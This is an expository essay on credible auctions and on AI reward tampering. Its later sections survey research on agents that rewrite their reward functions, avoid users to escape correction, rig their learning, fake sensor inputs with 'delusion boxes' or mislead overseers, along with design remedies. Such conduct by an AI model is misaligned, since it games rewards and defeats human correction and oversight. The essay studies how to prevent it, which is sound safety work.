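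The basic result also assumes that the bidders' values come from the same distribution. Suppose Ann's value could be anything from 0 to 2, while Ben's still lies between 0 and 1. If Ben quits at 0.6, stopping earns 0.60. Pushing Ann to a price of 1 earns 1/1.4, or about 0.71, on average, so the auctioneer would lie. Akbarpour and Li fix this by letting the announced rules treat the two bidders differently. In this example, Ann must stay 0.5 ahead of Ben, so she has to accept 1.1 to beat his 0.6. With this handicap in the rules, the auctioneer has no reason to secretly push Ann's price higher.

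The distribution of values must also be regular, meaning that a bidder's virtual value always rises with their value. The virtual value is the revenue a seller can expect from being willing to sell to someone with that value, minus what the seller loses by charging less to people who value the object more. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value of *v* is 2*v* − 1, which is positive only above 1/2, so the reserve is 1/2. If the distribution isn't regular, a modified ascending auction in which the price jumps over certain ranges is still credible.

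Finally, Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders' values are independent. Economists had shown that when values are correlated, an honest auctioneer can often take everything the winner is willing to pay by making payments depend on the other bidders' reports. In the supplement to *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li show that a credible auction cannot always do this. In a version of their example, Ben's value is either 1 or 2, Ann's is either 3 or 4, and the two tend to be high or low together. To take everything, the auctioneer must always sell to Ann at her full value. But the price can't depend on Ann's value, because she would always give whichever answers led to the lower price. It can't depend on Ben's value either, because the auctioneer would always claim that Ben had the value that made Ann pay more. The price must therefore be fixed, and it can be at most 3 if Ann is always to buy,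 so she gains at least 1 when her value is 4.

Which property to give up depends on the sale. Advertising auctions that must finish within milliseconds leave no time for rising prices, so the seller must choose between a first-price and a second-price auction. In *Simplifying programmatic*, Google announced that its Ad Manager auctions would change from second-price to first-price. Under the trilemma, first-price is the better choice for a seller whose buyers suspect cheating, but Google presented the change as a simplification, so the change is weak evidence that credibility was the reason.

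First-price auctions are vulnerable to cheating by bidders, because a bidder who sees the rival bids can win by barely exceeding them. Porter and Shoham estimate that with two bidders, each of whom has a 50% chance of being able to cheat in this way, the seller loses about 12% of the revenue. That is less than the 33% that an honest seller loses in a second-price auction when bidders think there is a 50% chance that the seller will cheat.

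Other remedies are possible, such as cryptographic proofs that the auctioneer followed the rules. Experiments like Dianat and Freer's can help show how often real sellers cheat when they have the chance.

### Why collecting every value at once is no longer harmless

By the revelation principle, we can replace the ascending auction with one in which Ann and Ben report their values to the auctioneer, who works out the price at which each would have quit. Ann wins and pays the price at which Ben would have quit. This is a second-price auction, and if the auctioneer is honest, the outcome is the same as in the ascending auction.

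But the auctioneer now knows that Ann's value is 100, whereas in the ascending auction the auctioneer would have learned only that it was more than 60. Converting the mechanism gives her the information she needs to cheat. Akbarpour and Li therefore do not restrict their search to mechanisms in which bidders report everything at once, because that would exclude the ascending auction.

Dequiedt and Martimort (2008), in *Mechanism Design with Bilateral Contracting*, had come close to the same idea. They study a principal, such as a manufacturer, who contracts separately with several agents, such as retailers. The manufacturer can lie to one retailer about what it learned from another. For example, it might exaggerate a competing retailer's efficiency to get better terms. Dequiedt and Martimort require that the principal not gain from such lies, and they prove a version of the revelation principle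 that includes this requirement.

This requirement leaves the employer worse off. If two contractors' costs tend to move together, an employer who is bound to be honest can check each report against the other and leave neither contractor any extra profit. An employer who hears both reports in private could falsely claim that they conflict and penalise one of the contractors. To prevent this, the contracts must make each contractor's pay depend less on the other's report, so the contractors keep some profit. In the published version, *Vertical Contracting with Informational Opportunism* (2015), Dequiedt and Martimort likewise find that a manufacturer's temptation to lie limits how far it can use one retailer's report to discipline another.

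Akbarpour and Li's definition of credibility is the same as Dequiedt and Martimort's requirement when participants report everything at once. Akbarpour and Li add an auctioneer who can talk to bidders in stages, which makes it possible to limit what she knows at each point.

Both papers differ from the older literature on limited commitment, in which the designer breaks no promise but leaves some decisions until after the reports arrive. Suppose a tenant tells her landlord how much a flat is worth to her, and he then sets next year's rent. If she always told the truth, he would charge her the full amount. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) shows that with a single participant, the designer can still ask for a direct report, and telling the truth can still be one of the participant's best choices. But the participant may sometimes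 lie, and if the tenant did, the landlord could not be sure of her value.

This result does not carry over to auctions, where several bidders normally have private information. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, find that when payments are possible, it extends to several participants only if at most one of them has private information. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, return to a single participant and treat how much the designer learns as part of the mechanism. The landlord could use a form that reveals only whether the tenant values the flat above a certain amount. The ascending auction protects Ann in a similar way, by limiting what the auctioneer finds out.

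The two approaches differ in what the designer is free to do after receiving the reports. The landlord may set next year's rent however he likes, whereas Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer has promised a complete set of rules and can break them only where no bidder would notice. For example, if neither Ann nor Ben accepts the reserve of 1/2, the auctioneer must keep the painting. In models of limited commitment, she could offer it again at a lower price, and bidders who expected this might hold back in the first sale. Credibility rules out secret cheating, but the auctioneer might still break a public promise never to reopen the sale.

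## Agents that can change their own reward function

Everitt and colleagues look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by rewriting its reward function, even though it still can. Similarly, an auctioneer in an ascending auction stays honest because lying would lose her money.

### How an agent could get at its reward function

An agent might use a software bug to reach the program that computes its reward. Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to change its own score. Everitt and colleagues compare this with a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that stimulated them and forgot to eat and sleep.

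An agent can also interfere with how people update its reward function. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

Designers could isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, doubt that this would keep working as agents improve, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a researcher's blog post, makes a similar argument about reward hacking, a broader term that covers gaming a reward as well as tampering with it. The post argues that people currently find and fix loopholes one at a time, while the optimisation power that finds new ones grows exponentially, and predicts that people will eventually fail to keep up. Neither source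 measures how quickly defences fail, and a defence may be useful until it does. Still, the argument explains the appeal of a safeguard that doesn't require designers to outwit the agent.

### A model in which the reward can change

Everitt and colleagues write the reward at step *t* as *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ), where *S*ₜ is the state of the world and the parameter Θ determines the reward function. They distinguish the intended parameter, Θ∗, which expresses what the designers want and never changes, from the implemented parameter, Θₜ, which is the one in use at step *t*. The agent receives *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), while the designers care about *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ∗).

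The implemented parameter can change between steps. The probability of each next value depends on the present value, the state, the agent's action and the intended parameter. The intended parameter is included because a user who knows what the designers want may correct the implemented one.

The designers expect this process to bring the implemented reward function into line with the intended one if certain conditions hold, for example that the agent does not edit the code or avoid the user. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. The conditions serve roughly the same purpose as Hurwicz's line between legal and illegal strategies, since the model includes moves that the conditions forbid.

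In this version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area times a diamond parameter, plus the number of rocks there times a rock parameter. The designers want diamonds, so they intend the parameters to be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the implemented values are mistakenly swapped at the start.

The agent can change the implemented values in two ways. If it steps onto the user's square, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. If it steps onto a parameter's square, that parameter flips between −1 and +1.

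Suppose the grid contains two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. The table gives the reward per step once the objects are in place.

| In the goal area | Parameters by then | Reward received | Value by the starting parameters | Value by the intended parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | Unchanged | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Two rocks and the diamond | Both +1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
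| The diamond | Corrected by the user | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it receives, so it sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. It can do this by flipping the diamond parameter, or by visiting the user, who corrects both parameters, and then flipping the rock parameter back to +1, so a visit to the user does not safeguard against this agent. This earns it the most reward possible, but the designers would have been better off if it had done nothing.

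### What a causal influence diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximises, and circles everything else. A solid arrow from *X* to *Y* means *X* can affect *Y*. A dotted arrow from *X* to a decision means the agent knows *X* when it decides.

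An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. In a diagram, influencing *X* can therefore be an instrumental goal only if *X* lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

When the reward function can change, the agent's first action *A*₁ can affect its next reward *R*₂ by two paths. The path *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂ goes through the state of the world, for example when the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area. The path *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *R*₂ goes through the reward parameters. Users care about the state and rarely about the parameters, so designers want the agent to earn reward only through the state.

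Everitt and colleagues first claim, based on the path through Θ₂, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. They say "may" because an arrow shows only that one thing *can* depend on another. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the arrows would be the same but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal if it has no such path, but it cannot prove that the goal exists. Showing that the standard agent does tamper in the grid requires comparing the rewards, as in the table.

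A related rule is that if every path from *X* to the agent's rewards passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence *X* is to learn more from it. Suppose a delivery robot reads a rain gauge before choosing between a covered route and an open one, and the gauge affects nothing else. The robot might clean the gauge, but it has no reason to falsify its reading. This rule is especially useful for studying agents that learn from users.

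These conclusions depend on the diagram's arrows, which are the modeller's assumptions about what can affect what. If the diagram leaves out a real influence, the agent could have a reason to tamper that the diagram doesn't show.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

At step *k*, a standard agent tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), summed from *t* = *k* + 1 to the last step, *m*.

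Everitt and colleagues change one subscript, so that the agent instead maximises the expected value of

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), summed over the same steps.

This is current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function in place when it chooses. A different Θₖ might have given it more reward, but Θₖ is already set when the agent acts, so the agent can't influence it. In the grid, the agent now uses the "starting parameters" column of the table, where two rocks are worth 2 and all three objects are worth only 1, so flipping the diamond parameter no longer raises its score.

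To plan in this way, the agent must be able to work out what the reward function would give for states it has only imagined. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this "query access". A standard agent may receive only a number at each step, which isn't enough.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces the idea of agents changing their own reward functions through several earlier papers. Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than keeping the existing code. The program measures usefulness with its current utility function, which scores possible futures, so it can replace that function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber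 was trying to build a machine that improves itself as well as possible, and its goals are protected because of how he defined improvement.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring discussed an equivalent design in 2011. The same year, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that apply a utility function to everything they have done and observed, instead of trying to collect a reward signal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a chess-playing agent to explain the difference. The agent types its moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If the agent gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step before, a steady 1 per step is worth 10 in total, and good play that averages 0.6 per step is worth 6.

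A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have after that step. It prefers 10 to 6, so it types the command. A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and also predicts how the change would affect its play. After the change, every move would seem equally good to it, so it would play badly. If bad play earns 0.1 per step, that future is worth only 1, so the agent keeps its utility function.

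Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove that always choosing the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent in any environment. In the worst case, such an agent would act only to survive and keep receiving its false rewards, and it could be hard to stop. They also prove that a realistic agent will modify itself only in ways that leave its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached the weaker result that an optimal agent *can* leave its utility function alone, assuming that an agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Their result holds for every optimal realistic agent, even one that breaks ties at random.

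An agent that judges the future by its present reward function can still change itself when that function favours the change. Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit* describes offering an agent an extremely high reward if it agrees to disable itself. An agent that maximises utility will accept if the reward exceeds anything it could otherwise earn. Calling such a change harmless means only that it is harmless by the agent's original utility function.

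It also doesn't stop the chess agent from hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened. The utility function would be intact, but its input would be false. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can alter their own inputs in this way. Schmidhuber similarly wrote that if an agent got the most reward by repeating one action that stimulated its pleasure centre, it might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

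Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested current-reward-function optimisation in another grid that borrows a rule from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Words in the grid describe what earns reward, and the agent can push them around. Diamonds earn the reward at first, but rocks are more numerous. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, while an agent that used the current reward function did not tamper. The standard agent received more reward, but the other agent did much better at collecting diamonds.

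Their agent learned to predict separately how many rocks and how many diamonds it would gather, without simulating whole futures, and maximised whichever the current words rewarded. The result supports the theory, but only in a small grid where the agent had access to the rules that determined its reward. The reward was also correct at the start, so the test shows that an agent can leave a good reward function alone but does not show that a user could correct a bad one.

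### Two ways to plan for a change of aim

An agent that always uses its present reward function may change its mind. If its reward function favours rocks at first and diamonds later, it may push rocks into the goal area and then take them out again. This is called time-inconsistency, and it can arise even when nobody changes the reward function. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that some ways of giving less weight to later rewards make an agent abandon its own plans, but that an agent that knows it will do this still has a rational policy.

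Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to deal with time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts what it will do after its reward function has changed and plans around it. It starts at the final step and finds the action it would choose under each reward function it might have by then. It then works backwards one step at a time, taking the later choices as given. Its later selves are like other players in a game, and its diagram shows a separate decision-maker at each step.

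A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its present reward function. When the function changes, it starts using the new one. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea to design agents that people can safely interrupt. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe the difference in terms of policies. A TI-ignoring agent predicts what will happen if it follows a policy forever, while an agent that considers TI predicts what will happen if it adopts the policy now and something may alter it later.

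In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the shortest path from the agent's starting square to the rocks and diamonds crosses the user's square. Suppose the agent has 20 steps. It can have its chosen objects in the goal area for the last 10 steps if it crosses the user's square, or for the last 8 if it goes around. At the start, it values two rocks in the goal area at 2 per step and the diamond at −1 per step.

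The TI-considering agent predicts that if it passes the user, it will later want the diamond instead of the rocks. Under its present reward function, that outcome would be worth 10 × (−1) = −10, while going around the user and gathering rocks is worth 8 × 2 = 16. It therefore avoids the user, gathers rocks and keeps its mistaken parameters. The agent does not touch the squares that hold the parameters, but avoiding the user still counts as tampering because it breaks one of the designers' conditions.

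The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will gather rocks either way, so passing the user seems to be worth 10 × 2 = 20, against 16 for going around. It takes the shorter route, past the user, who corrects its parameters on the way. The agent now values the diamond at 1 and the two rocks at −2, so it gathers the diamond, as the designers intended.

Everitt and colleagues claim that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The agent can influence its actions at step 2 by influencing Θ₂, and it wants those actions to serve its present aim. It might still accept a change that leaves the best actions the same, such as doubling every reward.

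Their third claim is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. This claim needs only two of the assumptions. The diagram of the agent's objective contains no path from Θ₂ to the rewards it maximises. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will generally try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later selves also pursue it. That argument does not apply to an agent that ignores how its later selves will differ.

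### Three assumptions and how they can fail

Both claims assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read the reward function and respond to it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might then change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose another robot will push ten rocks into the goal area for any agent whose code rewards diamonds. A rock-gathering agent could gain ten rocks by rewriting its code to reward diamonds. A TI-considering agent would weigh this gain against the rocks it would remove once it wanted diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent would ignore that loss, so it would have more reason to rewrite its code.

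Both claims also assume that the reward function is state-based, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is running then. A designer worried about tampering might break this assumption by accident, for example by having the reward function give a penalty whenever anyone changes it. Even a TI-ignoring agent would then have a reason to stop the user from correcting the reward function, because the penalty would count against any plan that led to a change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues considered punishing self-modification and concluded that it was unnecessary. Such punishment would also discourage useful changes, such as rewriting code to run faster.

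The claim about TI-considering agents also requires the reward function to be uninformative, meaning that once the agent knows the present state and its action, knowing its reward function does not help it predict the next state. This fails if the agent can learn something from how people react to a change in its reward function. For example, a household robot that would work differently if it knew its owner was at home could alter its reward function and see whether anyone reversed the change. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do this, because it plans as though its later selves will not observe any later reward functions.

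Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not fully satisfy these assumptions. They argue that stating them still helps designers judge, case by case, how far each one fails and with what consequences. Privacy seems the hardest to guarantee, because a company may publish its agent's reward function, or other agents may work it out from what the agent does.

### Protecting the reward function or leaving it correctable

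A TI-considering agent will do what its designers want only if its reward function was right at the start, and a TI-ignoring agent only if its reward function is right when it acts. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues judged the same indifference more harshly in the 2016 paper. They describe an "ignorant" agent, the forerunner of the TI-ignoring agent, which evaluates the future by its present utility function and assumes that it will keep its present policy. They prove that it is indifferent between modifying itself and not, and warn that it might therefore damage its own circuits or adopt a bad policy by accident. The later work treats indifference as an advantage, because an agent with no reason to protect its reward function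 also has no reason to resist the user. But it would not resist a hacker either, so someone else has to guard its reward function.

A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from hackers and accidents if it can, but it also resists correction. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list two further drawbacks. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about their values, it would prefer to become an agent that no longer learned. It might also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the reward it expects. Their proof that it makes only harmless changes assumes it knows what each change would do, so a real agent might still harm itself by mistake.

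In the grid, the TI-ignoring agent clearly does better, but only because the reward function is wrong at the start and the user is trustworthy. If the starting parameters had been right and an impostor had stood on the user's square, the TI-considering agent would have avoided the impostor and gathered the diamond, while the TI-ignoring agent would have walked past and let the impostor change its aim. People rarely write a complex reward function correctly the first time, which favours TI-ignoring agents for most new systems. A TI-considering agent is easier to justify when its designers have tested the reward function thoroughly and can't supervise the agent.

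Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes another way to make an agent accept correction. When the reward function changes, the agent receives a one-off extra reward that makes up for what it loses by the change. If it could have earned another 20 under the old reward function and can earn 10 under the new one, the extra reward is 10. They prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward function before the change and for the new one afterwards. Until the change, it acts as if it would always pursue the old reward, as a TI-ignoring agent does. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it can foresee the change, but it still has no reason to prevent it.

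The way developers train an agent may also affect which kind they get, whether or not they intend it. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that agents may learn to be TI-considering under some versions of SARSA, a method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may lead to TI-ignoring agents. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety, researcher David Lindner described the more drastic step of preventing later rewards from influencing how the agent learns to act now. An agent trained this way gains nothing from tampering with its reward signal to benefit later, although it may still seek approval by bad means within a single step.

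Some recent work in decision theory suggests that protecting an aim and correcting it need not conflict. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that, under broad conditions, an agent that is uncertain about its own values can expect to gain by pausing to refine them. But the rock-gathering agent isn't uncertain, because its reward function values a rock at exactly +1 and any correction counts as a loss under that function. An agent could benefit from the result only if it treated its current reward function as a guess about what the designers want.

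A TI-ignoring agent doesn't do this either, so it has no reason to look for the user. In the example with 20 steps, the user happened to be on the shortest route. If visiting the user had required a two-step detour, the agent would have compared 16 with 20, gone straight to the rocks and kept its mistaken reward function.

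## Agents that can influence the feedback and sensors behind their reward

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that, unlike a TI-ignoring agent, expect people to improve the agent's reward function and plan for it. Such an agent has a reason to find the user, but it may also have a reason to influence the user's feedback or its own sensor readings, since its reward depends on both.

### Learning a goal and choosing one

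*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so a child who aims for it scores 10, while a child who aims for medicine scores 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Her answer teaches the child nothing, because the child already knew what she would say and asked her to get the easier goal.

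They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it will end up with on average, and unriggable if they can't. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols, for every reward function *R* and every complete history *h* of actions and observations,

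*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*), summed over the possible environments *μ*.

The agent's actions affect *h*, and so its beliefs about *μ*, but they don't affect the link from *μ* to *R*.

The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent they ask. It is still influenceable, because in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on whom the child asks and not just on facts about the family.

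An unriggable process can still produce bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White, with a reward if White wins, or as Black, with a reward if Black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the colours. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

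Uninfluenceability is not a complete safeguard either. It stops an agent from steering what it learns, but designers still have to give the agent something sensible to learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same optimal behaviour. Some uninfluenceable process with strange enough reward functions would therefore also have the chess agent play to lose.

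A riggable process can make an agent do worse on every goal it might adopt. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the goal, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. But the visit to the mother wastes a point whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor.

### Treating feedback as evidence

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. One is direct learning, in which the intended reward parameter Θ∗ is a hidden variable and the agent tries to maximise the reward that Θ∗ assigns. The agent treats users' messages and corrections only as evidence about Θ∗. In the model, at least, it has no implemented reward function to tamper with.

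This agent may go out of its way to find the user. Suppose again that visiting the user takes a two-step detour, which leaves the agent 8 steps of reward instead of 10, and that the agent thinks the designers are equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If they want rocks, two rocks are worth 2 per step and the diamond −1; if they want diamonds, the values are −2 and 1. Without more information, either choice is worth 0 on average. After visiting the user, the agent knows which to gather and expects an average of 1.5 per step, or 12 over 8 steps, so it makes the detour.

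The result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If it had been more than 87.5% sure that the designers wanted rocks, it would have expected more reward from going straight to the rocks. Designers therefore have to choose the agent's initial beliefs about Θ∗ carefully.

Everitt and colleagues' fourth claim is that the only instrumental goal a direct-learning agent may have for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim uses the same three assumptions as the one about TI-considering agents, but applies them to the user's data instead of the reward function. Under these assumptions, every path from the data to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, so by the path rule the agent's only motive for influencing the data is to learn from them.

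That motive can still lead to harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. An agent that knows the intended reward function counts harm to the user has a reason to hold back, but this agent is asking questions because it doesn't yet know that function.

The agent also needs a rule for how likely each piece of data is under each possible value of Θ∗. It can't learn this rule from experience, because it never observes Θ∗, so the designer has to supply it. Suppose calm users who want diamonds say so nine times in ten, and calm users who want rocks say "diamonds" one time in ten. Hearing "diamonds" from a calm user should then raise the agent's confidence that the user wants diamonds from 50% to 90%. But a frightened user might say "diamonds" regardless of what they want, in which case the agent's confidence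 should stay at 50%. If the designer wrote only the rule for calm users, the agent would treat the frightened user's answer as strong evidence.

A common way to work out the rule is to assume that users act rationally apart from occasional mistakes. Everitt and colleagues object that data the agent has tampered with need not fit this pattern. Untouched data may not fit it either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling human feedback assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time, which is wrong for someone still learning what they like. A poor rule can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

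### The goal the agent would have had

The other way to make learning uninfluenceable is to have the agent pursue a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed policy that its designers consider safe. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise whatever someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

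In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid version of the career example. The banker reward function gives 10 for money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for a stethoscope. Every move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is the average of the two functions. The safe policy is to go to the mother, so they take her answer as correct. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual agent 1,000 times in each setting. The table gives the values of the policies the agents learned.

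| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct reward function | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, banker or doctor equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the standard agent never asks either parent. An answer would commit it to a goal worth at most 1, but if it stays uncertain, the money is worth half of 10, or 5. In the second row, the agent already knows what the mother will say but still walks to her, because her answer changes its reward only after she gives it. When all four combinations are possible, it asks the father because he is nearer, and his answer is wrong half the time.

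The counterfactual agent does at least as well in every row when measured by the correct reward function. But the test was tiny, and the agent was told which policy was safe.

Everitt and colleagues' fifth claim is that, under the assumptions about privacy, state-based rewards and uninformativeness, a counterfactual agent's only instrumental goal for its implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists counterfactual evaluation among the conditions that remove the incentive to tamper. That listing is too strong if tampering includes forcing information out of users, which Everitt and colleagues' claim does not rule out.

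A counterfactual agent may also ignore a correction that matters. If it piles rocks in front of a door and the user objects, the agent may disregard the objection because nobody would have complained under the safe policy.

Everitt and colleagues say that the counterfactual approach needs no hand-written rule about user data if the agent can learn how users make corrections and users would make them the same way under the safe policy. But their pseudocode starts from a prior over the intended reward function and infers that function from the corrections, so the approach may reduce the designer's work without eliminating it.

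Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will ever change the learning process. If that process goes wrong, the user can replace it, and the agent, like other TI-ignoring agents, has no reason to resist.

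Other designs limit what the agent can gain from feedback. In decoupled approval, for example, users judge hypothetical actions. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent trained one step at a time with an overseer's approval can have an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. Such an agent would gain nothing from a long plan to take over the feedback channel, though it might still mislead the overseer about its current action.

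### The delusion box

An overseer can judge only what they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) models a setting where a person and an AI assistant each see only part of the world, and the assistant can affect what the person observes. A program that computes reward is similarly limited to the observations it receives.

Ring and Orseau use the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box, which transforms the input from the world before the agent receives it. If that input includes the agent's reward, the agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 every time.

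The agent uses the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Honest work is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), since the agent can earn at most 1 per step if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 71% if honest work earns 0.6 and about 91% if it earns 0.9. Earning more from honest work raises this threshold but only delays use of the box, because an agent that explores can bring *P* as close to 1 as it likes.

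An agent without a reward signal may still use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau argue, without full proofs, that an agent seeking a goal defined by its observations would use the box to show itself the goal, and that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it to make its observations easy to predict. Of their four types of agent, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, notes that the comparison with rats stimulating their own pleasure centres is precise only for agents with a reward signal.

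### Modelling the sensor

Everitt and colleagues study the problem with diagrams in which the observation at step *t* is *O*(*S*ₜ; Θᴼₜ). The parameter Θᴼₜ describes how the sensor turns the state into an observation, and it normally varies somewhat, as when a robot turns its head. An agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features outside the range the designers intended. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a simpler model, in which a function converts the reward the agent should have seen into the one it does see. If the agent has rigged its reward sensor, the function turns every reward into 1.

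An agent that holds a photograph in front of a camera changes the relationship between the image and the features that matter for the task, such as the number of diamonds in the goal area. The camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it.

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting a particular square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues' sixth claim is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to do this, because its action can affect its observation, and therefore its reward, through Θᴼ.

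Faking the view makes it harder for the agent to find its way around. This discourages tampering to some extent, but only while the agent and the reward function share a sensor. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see. Adding a separate camera as a check could therefore make tampering more attractive.

### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to compute the reward from all of the agent's actions and observations, not just its latest observation. The reward function could then detect that a diamond appeared just after the agent visited the square that produces fakes.

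Everitt and colleagues' seventh claim is that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering. The idea of the proof is almost trivial. The history includes the agent's actions, so the reward function can reward the agent only while it follows the right policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent that moves up, moves right and stops. But a designer who could write that reward function could more easily program the route directly, so the claim doesn't show that anyone can find a useful one.

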